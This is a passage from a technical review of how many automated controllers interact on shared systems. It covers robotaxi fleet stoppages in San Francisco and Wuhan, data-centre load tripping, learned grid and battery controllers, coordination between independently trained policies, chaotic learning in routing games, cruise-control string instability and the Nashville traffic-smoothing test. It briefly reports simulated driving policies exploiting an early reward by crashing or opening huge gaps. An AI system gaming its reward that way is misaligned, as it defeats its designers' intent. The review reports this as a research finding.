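*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles in the city between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the emergency, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo vehicle delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency believes it undercounted the incidents because its staff were busy with the emergency.

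The vehicles shared a trigger, a rule for what to do when unsure, and a pool of remote staff. Waymo said the rule was a precaution from its early deployment that no longer suited the size of its fleet. Philip Koopman, a self-driving vehicle safety expert quoted by Fortune (2025), said the cars' software had apparently not failed and called the event an "operational management failure". The evidence therefore points to a company procedure more than to anything the vehicles had learned, although trained models may have affected how often they asked for help. A commentary from Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, notes that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, which is hard to resolve if remote staff treat each vehicle separately.

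Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that Waymo's director of product management told a city hearing the company can now instruct the whole fleet in a regional outage, so vehicles at dark signals don't have to send requests. This takes the load off the shared queue, but it also gives the vehicles another shared input, so if someone marked the wrong area, every vehicle there would act on the same mistake.

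### The Wuhan stoppage

A second fleet stopped in Wuhan, China, on March 31, 2026. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that taxis from Apollo Go, Baidu's driverless service, were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer cited by Reuters (2026) said that at least 100 vehicles were affected. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reported that some passengers were stuck for hours and that videos showed other vehicles rear-ending the stopped taxis. No injuries were reported.

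The police blamed a "system failure" and were still investigating the next day. Apollo Go's customer service mentioned network abnormalities, according to the trade site EVMagz. If that is right, the vehicles stopped because they had lost a shared service, and a fleet with hand-written driving rules could have stopped too. The early accounts, unlike those from San Francisco, mention no disturbance outside the company's own systems.

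Neither event involved independently trained controllers, since each fleet ran one company's driving software. Both events are evidence of what happens when ρ is close to 1.

### Whether different vendors reduce the risk

Having several vendors should help. If the 100 data centres were split equally among four vendors, and equipment behaved identically within each vendor's product line but independently between vendors, the spread would fall from 900 to 450 megawatts. Because the spread shrinks only with the square root of the number of vendors, reducing it to 225 megawatts would take sixteen.

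Real data centres vary in how they respond to faults. After the first events, Dominion installed meters at 51 of them. According to its slides in NERC's conference package, some sites stayed fully connected through a fault, regardless of how close they were to it. Sites of the same company sometimes responded differently to similar voltage dips, so variety does not come only from using different vendors. This variety did not prevent a large loss of load in 2026, equal to roughly 59% of the combined maximum demand of about 6,400 megawatts at the two clusters of data centres where load disconnected.

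Variety in settings also helps only when the disturbance falls between them. The same package includes slides from Schneider Electric, a maker of backup-power equipment, on one of its product families. With the older firmware, most models in that family switch to battery when the voltage falls below 50% of normal, while one switches at 63%. A dip to 55% would switch only that model. A dip to between 25% and 40%, as on the Virginia grid in 2024, would switch them all if the voltage fell that far at the equipment.

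New firmware for these products keeps them in normal operation through short, deep dips and returns the load to the grid quickly afterwards. A single update can therefore correct the behaviour of many sites, as the software changes did at West Murray, but a faulty update could affect just as many.

Owners can also undo the benefit of having many vendors by copying designs between sites. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), a Power Magazine article by Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues that the industry copied reference designs from campus to campus and that "correlated design produced correlated tripping", even though no single setting was wrong. This is one engineer's opinion, and Dominion's measurements suggest that the copying was far from complete. Still, there is a precedent. PJM points out that wind and solar inverters once had similarly sensitive settings and disconnected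 during minor disturbances.

### Shared data, shared models and simultaneous updates

Learned controllers from different developers could respond similarly for reasons that are harder to see than a shared setting. Two companies might train battery-trading controllers on the same three years of published prices. A price pattern that never occurred in those years would be new to both controllers, and they might make the same mistake or different ones, depending on how each policy generalizes to unfamiliar conditions.

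A shared *foundation model*, a large general model that developers adapt to their own tasks, is probably a stronger link. Each developer's extra training changes the model's behaviour mainly in the situations that training covers. In other situations, the controllers may keep the behaviour they inherited. If each controller's response is the sum of a part common to all of them and an independent part, then ρ is the common part's share of the variance. If that share were 10%, the spread for 400 sites would be more than six times that for 400 independent sites. Neither the data centres nor the taxi fleets provide an estimate of this share for learned controllers, because the data centre equipment was conventional and each fleet had a single developer.

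If a company updates its whole fleet overnight, any new fault is in every vehicle the next morning. Updating 5% of the vehicles first and waiting a week limits the damage from faults that show up in ordinary use, but does much less against faults that appear only in a rare event or a large fleet. Waymo's confirmation rule, for example, had worked well in smaller outages, and the backlog formed only when hundreds of vehicles met dark traffic signals on the same evening.

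## What independent training adds

A learned controller that shares a line with others faces the same limits on gain and delay as a hand-designed one. An engineer who knows about neighbouring controllers can lower the gain to allow for them. Training fits the policy to the environment the developer supplies, so the policy won't account for neighbours unless the simulation includes them.

### Training without the neighbours

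Liu, Giraldo and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Reinforcement Learning Using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation*, came close to testing this directly. They placed batteries at three points of a simulated low-voltage network with 18 nodes and trained a controller for each battery separately. Each controller trained on a simple circuit model fitted to readings from its battery's own smart meter, with a neural network to correct the model's errors. The reward penalised power use and any voltage more than 5% from normal.

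When Liu and colleagues ran one controller at a time, each made the voltage at its own node steadier and kept it within limits more often. When all three ran together, they sometimes charged at the same time and pulled the voltage below the lower limit. The researchers explain that a controller whose neighbours do nothing during training has to act strongly to hold its own voltage, so it learns responses that are too strong when the neighbours also act.

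The paper tested two remedies together. The controllers told one another what they intended to do and adjusted their actions, and a common factor scaled every action down. With three controllers, the voltages stayed within limits as long as the factor was above about 0.5, but with six it had to be below about 0.4. No single setting worked for both, so adding three batteries would have meant changing the setting on the three already there. The controllers used a model to make their adjustments, and the paper suggests fitting it to records of them running without coordination. A real network might therefore have to run for a while in the uncoordinated state that the remedy is meant to prevent.

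The simulation used 15-minute steps and calculated only steady voltages, so it could show the batteries overshooting together but not a fast oscillation. One team trained all the controllers with the same method, and batteries from different companies might differ enough to spread out their charging.

Joint training, by contrast, seems to encourage controllers to respond less. *GridLearn* (2021) trained a group of building controllers together on a simulated grid and suggests that such controllers would probably learn to do this to avoid collectively overreacting.

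*Graph-Based Inference and Topology-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Railway Network Management* (2026) reports a milder effect of training an agent without its neighbours. Researchers trained a maintenance agent on one isolated part of a railway network and copied it to 1,016 parts. Its lifetime costs were higher than those of agents trained together on a 52-part network, because it missed the savings from maintaining neighbouring parts at the same time. However, the copies were not trained separately, and the harm was financial rather than a loss of stability.

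### Familiar partners and strangers

Researchers have measured the effect of unfamiliar partners far more thoroughly in cooperative games. The usual training method is *self-play*, in which a policy trains with copies of itself. *Cross-play* then pairs it with partners it did not train with. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes the difficulty of coordinating with such partners as a mismatch between training and use, because policies that train together adapt to one another, and an unfamiliar partner leads them into situations that training did not prepare them for.

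*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. Two players each choose one of three actions at the same time. They score 2 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, −2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 1 if either chooses the third.

A pair that trains together will settle on the first or the second action, since both give the top score. The game favours neither, so about half of all pairs will settle on each. When players from different pairs play together, they score 2 half the time and −2 the other half, for an average of 0. They would do better by always choosing the third action, but they have no reason to learn this in self-play. More training would not help, because every player already gets the highest possible score with its own partner.

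*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports results from three larger games: Overcooked V2, in which two cooks share a kitchen, and the cooperative card games Hanabi and Yokai. The table compares ordinary self-play with policies written by a coding agent, a language model (here Claude Fable 5.1) that writes and tests programs. The strangers are policies from other runs of the same method.

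| Game | Self-play, familiar partner | Self-play, stranger | Coding agent, familiar partner | Coding agent, stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked V2, an easier kitchen | 172 | 36 | 200 | 196 |
| Overcooked V2, a kitchen where partners must agree on a convention during play | 145 | −81 | 174 | 172 |
| Yokai, nine cards | 7.5 | 1.6 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Hanabi | 24.5 | 15.6 | 20.6 | 19.5 |

The self-play policies lost most of their score in Overcooked V2 and Yokai when paired with policies they had not trained with, even though these partners came from the same training code and differed only in their random starting points. A developer who tested such a policy only with its own copies would not have seen the problem.

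The coding agents show that the loss is avoidable. Each had two hours to write a policy that would work with independently written partners, and could test it only against programs from its own session. Policies from OpenAI and Anthropic models also worked together, and these mixed pairs beat the best earlier method's score with unfamiliar partners in every tested setting of Overcooked V2 and Yokai.

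The result depended on what the researchers asked the models to do. When told to maximise the score with copies of their own policy, the more capable models scored higher but had a larger gap between their scores with familiar partners and with strangers. Better AI might therefore make the problem worse if developers tune controllers only to their own tests.

Chirra and colleagues add that knowledge the models share from their original training may have helped the policies coordinate. On a grid, that shared knowledge could make too many controllers respond at once.

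### Whether a common method is enough

Forkel and colleagues studied a simpler way to make separate runs agree, by rewarding a policy during training for keeping its choices random. They proved that with a large enough reward, an idealised form of training reaches the same policy from any starting point. That policy avoids arbitrary choices, such as preferring the first action to the second in the example above. In Hanabi, a moderate reward was enough to close the gap. Chirra and colleagues list scores of 24.5 with familiar partners and 24.4 with strangers trained by the same method.

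The method made these policies compatible with one another, but they did badly with partners of a different design, scoring 11.6 with bots trained on records of human games and 4.4 with a bot that follows written human conventions. The method also hurts performance in some games. In Yokai, a reward large enough to make every run agree produced extremely poor policies.

Written conventions worked better. When Chirra and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 a description of the conventions the bot follows, the score with that bot rose from 14.9 to 20.3, compared with 21.1 when the bot plays with a copy of itself.

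In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether differences in programming add to the loss when everyone agrees on a method. They made 22 versions of one method, discarded the 11 that played poorly even with their own partners, and paired policies from the remaining 11. The average score in Yokai was 4.89 for policies from different runs of the same version and 4.85 for policies from different versions, so the programming details made no measurable difference. This is encouraging for parties who can agree on a training method, which competing suppliers of grid equipment have not done, but the study covers only one game, and a single team wrote all the versions.

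These losses may be smaller on real infrastructure. A grid has a published voltage target, so separately trained controllers aim for the same voltage. But the target does not determine who should respond, how strongly or how soon. In the two-trader balancing game, for example, either trader can learn to be the one that responds, so two traders from different pairs may both have learned to respond.

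### Controllers that keep learning

When several controllers keep learning after installation, each one's update changes what the others learn from. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) analysed this for drivers choosing between two roads.

The cost of using a road is proportional to its traffic. After each trip, every driver becomes less likely to choose a road that was costly. If x is the share of drivers on the first road, the share on the next trip is

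x′ = x / (x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b))).

Here b is the share at which both roads take the same time. The number a grows with traffic and with the *learning rate*, which sets how much drivers change their choices after one trip. When the learning rate is low, a is proportional to the number of drivers times the learning rate.

Dividing x′ by 1 − x′ makes the rule simpler:

x′ / (1 − x′) = x / (1 − x) × exp(−a(x − b)).

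Taking logarithms, with L = ln(x / (1 − x)), gives

L′ = L − a(x − b).

Now suppose that x differs from b by a small amount e. The slope of L is 1/(x(1 − x)), so L differs from its equilibrium value by about e/(b(1 − b)). Putting this into the equation for L′ gives

e′ / (b(1 − b)) = e / (b(1 − b)) − ae,

and therefore

e′ = (1 − a b(1 − b)) e.

This equation has the same form as the one for the shared voltage, with ab(1 − b) in place of the loop gain Nk. The slope at equilibrium is 1 − ab(1 − b), and the drivers settle only if ab(1 − b) is below 2. The limit on a is 8 if the roads are identical (b = 0.5) and about 9.5 if b is 0.7. Either way, doubling the traffic roughly halves the highest safe learning rate, so a rate that worked when few cars used a navigation program can fail once many do.

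With identical roads and a = 10, the slope is −1.5. An excess of 1 percentage point on the first road becomes a shortfall of 1.5 points, then an excess of about 2.25. The swings grow until the first road's share alternates between 14.5% and 85.5%. Average travel time per driver is then about 50% above the minimum possible. At a = 20, the share alternates between 0.7% and 99.3%, and average travel time is nearly double the minimum. Chotibut and colleagues proved that, with identical roads, almost every starting point leads to such a two-step cycle when a exceeds 8.

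Behaviour can be more complicated when the roads differ from each other. With b = 0.7, as a rises, the share first alternates between two values, then cycles through four, and eventually becomes chaotic. Chotibut and colleagues proved that chaos occurs for every b other than 0.5 once a is large enough. They use Li–Yorke chaos, which requires a very large set of starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate again. Predicting the traffic far ahead would then require knowing the present share more precisely than is possible.

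Throughout, the share averaged over many trips is exactly b. A traffic count averaged over months would look balanced, just as the quarter-hour accounts hid the swings between batteries.

The result builds on *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (2017), which studied cycles and chaos under the same learning rule. Other papers tested how far the result extends. *Family of chaotic maps from game theory* (2018) proved that chaos also arises with only two learners if the learning rate is high enough. *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (2023) found that letting the learning rate adjust over time did not remove the chaos. However, *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022) found that memory loss can prevent it.

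Learning can also make a system less sensitive to delay. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) describes a simulation in which 240 agents decided whether to break a rule while an institution punished them based on old information. The table shows how two types of agent behaved.

| Agents | No delay | With delay |
|---|---|---|
| React at once to the latest signal | Stable in every run | 96% of runs had very large swings by a delay of about eight steps |
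| Learn from past punishments | Stable in about 42% of runs | 66% of runs had very large swings at a delay of 20 steps |

Memory of past punishments made the learners slower to exploit quiet periods, which helped when their information was out of date. But when there was no delay, their learning itself caused oscillations. The model describes social behaviour, so its percentages can't be used to predict how grids or roads will behave.

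The simplest way to avoid these problems is to stop training controllers before they are installed. This may not remove the loop entirely, because developers retrain policies as conditions change. If several companies each retrain every month on the latest data, each new policy responds to conditions that the others' previous policies helped create. The loop then advances once a month, and any oscillation could last for years.

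### A gain that changes with conditions

Even a frozen policy can be hard to check, because its gain can differ between operating conditions. Many neural networks are piecewise linear, so their gain can also jump between two nearly identical conditions.

Suppose two batteries share a line and have the same learned policy. At each step, each battery corrects 50% of the voltage error when it is half full and 110% when it is nearly full.

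| Condition of the two batteries | Total gain | Factor per step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both half full | 1.0 | 0 | Error disappears at once |
| One half full, one nearly full | 1.6 | −0.6 | Error dies out |
| Both nearly full | 2.2 | −1.2 | Error grows |

Each battery alone is stable whether it is half full or full. The pair would also pass a linear check if the engineer ran it with at least one battery half full. But batteries that charge from the same midday sun tend to be full at the same time, so the pair may be unstable on most sunny afternoons.

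Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten controllers with four operating conditions each have more than a million combinations. Hand-designed controls can have the same problem. The West Murray solar farms, for example, oscillated only in weak sunlight. But an engineer who has the design of such a control can look up where its settings change. A neural policy has no list of these points, and if a company keeps its policy secret, its neighbours have to measure the gain from outside.

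### Evidence that learning can stabilise

A gain that varies can also be useful. In *Policy Gradient-Based EMT-in-the-Loop Learning to Mitigate Sub-Synchronous Control Interactions*, Mukherjee, Hossain and colleagues (2025) built a detailed simulation of the 2009 oscillation between wind turbines and series capacitors in South Texas. Raising a gain in the turbines' converter control from 2 to 4 set off an oscillation. They then trained a neural network to choose the gain from the wind farm's recent power output, with a reward that fell as the oscillation's energy rose. In the test, a badly set gain started an oscillation at 1 second, and the oscillation shrank greatly after the learned policy took over at 5 seconds.

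The result has limits even for a single wind farm. The simulated current oscillated at 12 hertz and the real one at 20 to 30. Because the researchers caused the oscillation by changing the gain, the policy may have done little more than undo that change. If two neighbouring farms used such policies, each farm would also affect the power readings that the other's policy uses to choose its gain. This would create a new feedback loop between the farms, which the experiment did not include.

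Papadopoulos and colleagues trained agents to operate a nine-node grid, with damping included in the reward. They evaluated five training runs over a total of 50,000 steps and found no operating point with negative damping. A second set of agents, trained only to prevent overloaded lines, ended with much poorer damping. Only the agents rewarded for damping used the generators' voltage settings. Training can therefore improve stability when the reward includes damping, at least where one learned controller acts on the whole grid.

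There is similar evidence from roads. In *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026), signal controllers trained at one level of traffic demand remained stable over a wider range of demands than MaxPressure, a hand-designed rule.

The strongest result with many learned controllers comes from *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), which simulated a 39-node grid with ten generators. Each generator had a storage unit and a small neural network that decided when to charge or discharge it. The test used short circuits of three durations at each of eight places, three of which had not appeared in training.

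| Controller | Trials stabilised, out of 24 | Average time to stabilise |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed, central, with data from the whole grid | 24 | 43.2 seconds |
| Hand-designed, local measurements only | 0 | – |
| Learned, local measurements plus two neighbours' frequencies | 24 | 12.0 seconds |

The learned controllers also used much less power than the central one. Al-Refai and colleagues attribute this to "a state-dependent gain schedule", in which the controllers act strongly just after the fault and less as the grid settles. This dependence on state also makes a learned policy hard to check at a single operating point.

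Some of the improvement may come from the extra information, because the local hand-designed controllers did not receive their neighbours' frequencies. The researchers left separating these effects to later work. They also report that in earlier studies, neural networks trained to imitate a central controller matched its decisions closely on stored data, but when run with only local measurements, they could not stabilise the grid unless the control was concentrated on generators with heavy rotors. A small error on stored data is therefore poor evidence that a controller will be stable in a closed loop.

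### Why joint training does not answer the question

The ten controllers trained together, although they ran separately afterward. They all received the same reward, which depended on the whole grid. During training, a shared network evaluated their actions using measurements from every generator. Every 100 rounds, the researchers averaged the controllers' ten neural networks, gave every generator the result as a common starting point, and let each controller adapt it for 20 more rounds.

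To repeat this, ten competing companies would have to share their measurements, their policies and a common reward. Some might agree to share part of this, since the method averages network weights without requiring the companies to publish them. But the shared network still needs everyone's measurements. The companies' goals also differ, since a battery owner who profits from price differences wants something different from a neighbour paid to steady the voltage.

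Joint training must also accommodate controllers added later. *PowerNet* (2020) trained controllers for a simulated group of small generators. To include a new generator, it added a part to the existing network of policies, linked it to its neighbours and adapted the whole system. This was faster than starting again, but it requires access to every policy already in service, and the developer of a new solar farm on a real grid cannot retrain the neighbouring inverters.

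The 24 successful trials therefore show that a set of learned policies can stabilise a simulated grid together using only local measurements and a little information from neighbours. They give almost no information about whether ten policies from ten companies would do the same. To find out, the researchers would have to train ten groups of controllers in separate simulations, take one controller from each group and run them on the same grid.

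Very few experiments combine separately trained controllers on a model of a physical network. The closest example is Liu and colleagues' study of batteries, which used three to six controllers, all trained by one research team with one method. Nobody appears to have run inverter policies from several teams together in a simulation detailed enough to show a 7-hertz oscillation.

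## Road traffic: following distance, route choice and signals

Cars from competing makers already follow one another under automatic control, and researchers have tested such mixed groups on tracks and public roads. Cars disturb the cars behind them within seconds, traffic signals affect one another over minutes, and one day's route choices affect the next day's.

### How a dip in speed grows along a line of cars

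Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed or, in slower traffic, at a set gap behind the car ahead. If that car slows briefly, the follower slows too. Let Aₙ be the size of the dip in speed at the nth car in a line. The line is *string stable* if Aₙ₊₁/Aₙ never exceeds 1, however quickly or slowly the leader's speed varies.

If each car amplifies the disturbance by 10%, a 1 km/h dip in speed becomes 1.1 km/h at the next car and 1.21 km/h at the one after. After ten cars it reaches 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 km/h. After 50 it would be 117 km/h, which is more than the speed of traffic on a busy motorway, so a car has to stop before then.

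Each of these cars can still be stable by itself. In the simplest model that Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, discuss, a car's acceleration is

(1/τ)(g/T − v),

where g is the gap to the car ahead, v is the car's own speed, T is the gap the controller aims for, measured in seconds, and τ is its response time. Behind a leader at constant speed, the car settles at the right gap for any positive τ and T. If the leader's speed oscillates at angular frequency ω, the follower's speed oscillates too, and the ratio of the follower's swing to the leader's is

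1 / √(1 + T(T − 2τ)ω² + T²τ²ω⁴).

If T is at least 2τ, the terms with ω are never negative, so the ratio never exceeds 1. With a shorter gap, the middle term is negative and slow oscillations grow. A response time of 1.2 seconds and a gap of 1.4 seconds give the 10% growth in the example, for an oscillation that repeats about every 12.6 seconds. A gap of 2.4 seconds would make the line string stable, but at 108 km/h it would increase the space between cars from 42 to 72 metres, so the road would carry fewer cars.

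Real systems also respond to the leader's speed, which relaxes the condition, and they have delays in their sensors and engines, which tighten it.

Cars on an open road, unlike inverters on a shared line, affect only the traffic behind them, so no feedback returns to the first car. The disturbance grows as it passes from car to car, rather than over time. A maker who tests one car behind another might see the second car slow by 1.1 km/h when the first slows by 1 km/h, and find nothing wrong.

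### Tests of commercial cruise control

Korbmacher and colleagues review tests of cruise control in cars sold to the public. Carmakers keep the control rules private, but given the dates, most were probably designed by hand.

| Year and place | Cars | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, public roads | 7, over almost 500 km | Lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable, with a risk of collision |
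| 2020, test track in Sweden | 5, from four makers | Clear signs of string instability |
| 2020, over 1,200 miles of driving | 7 different cars | Every car was string unstable at every setting tested |
| 2021, test track in Hungary | 10 | String instability again |

In one run with eight cars, a 6 mph drop in speed grew to 19 mph, and the last car fell below the lowest speed at which its cruise control worked. If the drop passed through seven followers, it grew by about 18% per car.

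Test results differ on how much a longer gap helps. A database that combines several experiments shows string stability at long gap settings and instability at short ones, but the seven cars in the 2020 test were unstable at every setting. Even the longest setting on those cars may have been too short for their response times. In the Swedish test, the cars took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to react.

Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the slow response to carmakers' preference for a smooth, comfortable ride. This benefits the car's buyer but exposes drivers further back to larger dips in speed. The Swedish result is the closest thing to direct evidence about separately developed controllers on a road, since the five cars came from four makers. It does not show that mixing makers caused the instability, because lines of similar cars can be unstable too.

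These results may not describe new cars, since the tests date from 2021 or earlier. *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025) tested a four-vehicle research platoon instead of commercial cars. The platoon's design, in which each vehicle uses information from two vehicles ahead, met the condition for string stability.

Communication between cars had also worked in earlier tests. In 2014, researchers drove a line of four cars that was string unstable with ordinary adaptive cruise control but string stable with a version that exchanged data between cars. Later work found a substantial improvement even when each car received data only from the one directly ahead. In ordinary traffic, however, competing makers would have to agree on the messages and fit the equipment, and Korbmacher and colleagues doubt that this will happen widely soon.

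### The Nashville road test

Human drivers are string unstable too. In a 2008 experiment, 22 people driving evenly spaced around a circular track produced a traffic jam without any obstacle. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) repeated the setup on a 260-metre circle, with one autonomous car controlled to damp the waves. Its hand-designed controller cut speed variance by 50% to 80% and fuel use by 20% to 40%.

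In November 2022, a consortium of universities and car makers tried the same idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville, where learned controllers later began to set the speed limits. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a fleet of 100 cars from Nissan, Toyota and Cadillac. A central server estimated traffic conditions, partly from data about three minutes old, and sent each car a target speed. An onboard controller combined the target with the car's own measurements.

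The controller on the Nissans was a learned policy. According to *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024), it adjusted the maximum speed and the following gap on the car's own cruise control, where the gap could be about 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds. It did not operate the brakes or the engine directly, so the carmaker's safety functions stayed in place.

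The researchers trained the policy in a single-lane simulator. The first car replayed speeds recorded on the real motorway, followed by the controlled car and 24 simulated human drivers, whom the researchers had deliberately made string unstable. The reward at each step was

1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v*)² − c₃E − c₄P,

where a is the car's acceleration, v* is the server's target speed, E is the average fuel use of the controlled car and the cars behind it, and P is 1 when the gap is too small or too large and 0 otherwise. The constants c₁ to c₄ set the weight of each penalty.

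Earlier versions of the reward counted only the controlled car's fuel. In simulation, policies trained on these rewards crashed to avoid further penalties or opened very large gaps. Even when they saved fuel for the controlled car, total fuel use did not improve. After the researchers included the cars behind in the reward, fuel economy for the whole simulated group rose by about 20%. At the same time, they gave the policy a longer horizon and a record of the leader's past speeds, so the gain may not be due entirely to the new reward.

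The policy that worked best in congestion slowed free-flowing traffic by 28% or more in simulation, so the researchers used it only below 60 mph and trained another for higher speeds.

### What the road test measured

Cameras recorded every vehicle on a 4.2-mile stretch, and the researchers compared vehicles at different distances behind the nearest controlled car. Comparing mornings with and without controlled cars would not have isolated the cars' effect, because traffic varied too much from day to day and the one day without them also had bad weather.

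Vehicles close behind a controlled car varied less in speed and had lower estimated fuel use. In slow traffic on the Friday, a measure of the spread in speed and acceleration was 10.23 for vehicles up to 300 metres behind a controlled car, 29% lower than the 14.40 for those 300 to 600 metres behind. Jang and colleagues call these findings preliminary.

The pattern fits wave smoothing, but vehicles close behind a controlled car were also travelling more slowly on average. Slower cars tend to burn less fuel per second even if no wave has shrunk, so part of the fuel difference may be due to speed alone. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) reports that the project aimed to improve energy efficiency by at least 10%, and notes that its energy results depend heavily on the accuracy of vehicle models. In one simulated traffic jam with 4% of cars controlled,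 fuel economy rose by 9.1%. Jang and colleagues give no corresponding total for the real road.

Learning was probably not essential to the effect. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in the same week of tests, a hand-designed controller on a single car in one of four lanes reduced speed oscillations in the traffic.

Unlike commercial cruise control, both kinds of controller were designed to help the traffic behind. The project's report, *CIRCLES*, presents this as the main departure from existing vehicle technology. A policy trained only for its own passengers' comfort would not have been rewarded for opening a gap and absorbing a wave. The learned policy was also trained in realistic, unstable traffic, and every car took its target speed from the same server.

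Lee and colleagues designed a common interface so that different teams could supply controllers for different cars in the fleet. The Toyotas accepted direct acceleration commands, while the Nissans and Cadillacs accepted only new cruise control settings. This suggests that controllers can work together without being identical if they share a target and an aim. But one consortium chose all of them, so the test provides little evidence about controllers from competing companies.

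It also provides little evidence about roads where most cars are automated. The controlled cars accounted for only about 1% of the recorded data points, although their share was higher in the morning peak, and they usually had human-driven cars between them. The shared server was also a weakness. It went offline for about ten minutes on the Wednesday, and on the Thursday it responded slowly or not at all because its calculations had become too demanding.

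### Queues between traffic signals

Suppose junction A sends traffic to junction B along a short road with room for 20 waiting cars, and the signals repeat every 90 seconds. If A releases 15 cars per cycle towards B and B lets only 12 through, the queue grows by three cars per cycle and fills the road after about ten minutes. A can then release only 12 cars per cycle, however long its signal stays green.

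If the controller at A has learned to give long queues more green time, it now extends a green that moves no extra cars, while traffic on the cross street waits. Cars that enter the junction without room to leave may block the cross street completely. The controller at B could help by giving the road from A more green time, but if its reward counts only the queues on its own approaches, that reward gives it no reason to favour the road from A over an equally full one.

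A full road also changes how the junctions interact. While the road has room, A's decisions affect arrivals at B but not the reverse, so a feedback loop cannot form. Once the queue reaches A, B's decisions determine how many cars can leave A, and the influence runs both ways. Tests in moderate traffic would therefore miss this two-way influence.

*Toward Dependency Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2025) proves within its model that such a blockage can change both what a neighbouring learned controller observes and what it does. A controller trained at an isolated junction may never have encountered a green signal with no traffic moving.

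*Vision-Based Density Estimation for Adaptive Traffic Control* (2026) summarises researchers' two main remedies: training the controllers jointly, or letting neighbouring junctions exchange information while they operate. Either is straightforward for a city that buys all its signals from one supplier, but where two authorities' roads meet, each authority would need access to the other's data.

*A Hierarchical Signal Coordination and Control System* (2025) states that independent learned signal controllers can capture little of the benefit of coordinated timing in congestion, and that performance across the network usually suffers. This is a general judgement about earlier methods, not a measured comparison. Measured comparisons would normally use controllers that learn in the same simulator and so are not independently trained.

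### Vehicles that learn their routes

The same limitation applies to the main simulations of route choice. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, compared several forms of training in a small simulation. Each day, 22 drivers travelled between the same two points by one of two routes. Where the routes met, traffic on the shorter route had to give way to traffic on the longer one.

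The human drivers could settle into either of two stable patterns. Trips averaged 53.1 seconds if they all took the shorter route and 65.9 seconds if they all took the longer one, but even on the longer route no driver could save time by switching alone. After 200 days the researchers replaced ten drivers with automated vehicles, each of which learned from its own travel times. The vehicles differed from the human drivers only in how they chose routes.

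A single learning vehicle quickly found the best route and barely affected anyone else. Seven standard algorithms were tested with ten learning vehicles for about 8,000 simulated days (roughly 22 years). Three trained each vehicle separately, and four shared some information during training.

| Algorithm | Training | Settled on the best choice? | Average trip, starting from the shorter route | Average trip, starting from the longer route |
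|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning vehicles | – | – | 53.1 s | 65.9 s |
| IPPO | Separate | Yes | 57.4 s | 65.9 s |
| MAPPO | Shared | Yes | 54.0 s | 65.9 s |
| ISAC | Separate | No | 71.8 s | 70.6 s |
| MASAC | Shared | No | 69.7 s | 71.3 s |
| IQL | Separate | No | 68.3 s | 69.7 s |
| VDN | Shared | No | 68.0 s | 70.2 s |
| QMIX | Shared | No | 67.0 s | 68.5 s |

Sharing information helped less than the choice of algorithm. MAPPO is the version of IPPO that shares information, and MASAC is the equivalent for ISAC. From the shorter route, MAPPO was 3.4 seconds faster than IPPO and MASAC was 2.1 seconds faster than ISAC, while the gap between the IPPO and ISAC families was about 15 seconds. From the longer route, sharing made no consistent difference.

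Under the five unsuccessful algorithms, the vehicles kept choosing between the two routes almost at random. Their choices did not show the regular swings or chaos that can occur in congestion games. Problems began with as few as three to five learning vehicles.

When everyone had started on the shorter route, the twelve remaining human drivers lost an average of 12 to 36 hours each over the whole experiment, depending on the algorithm, or about 5 to 16 seconds per trip. When everyone had started on the longer route, the humans broke even or gained up to about 2 seconds per trip, because they stayed on the road with priority while some automated vehicles left it.

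In a further test, each human driver could also change routes, with a probability of 10%. IPPO and MAPPO then moved the system from the faster pattern to the slower one, with average trips of 70.1 and 72.3 seconds. Although the vehicles had adapted successfully to the traffic around them, everyone was worse off. This result is weaker evidence than the others because real drivers change routes for reasons, not at random with a fixed probability.

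### From a small simulation to a city

Psarou and colleagues also argue that vehicles learning routes at the same time will either destabilise road networks or take so long to learn that traffic suffers. They reason that existing simulators represent human route choice too poorly to train such vehicles, so much of the learning would have to happen on real streets. They call for better simulators, standard tests and cautious deployment.

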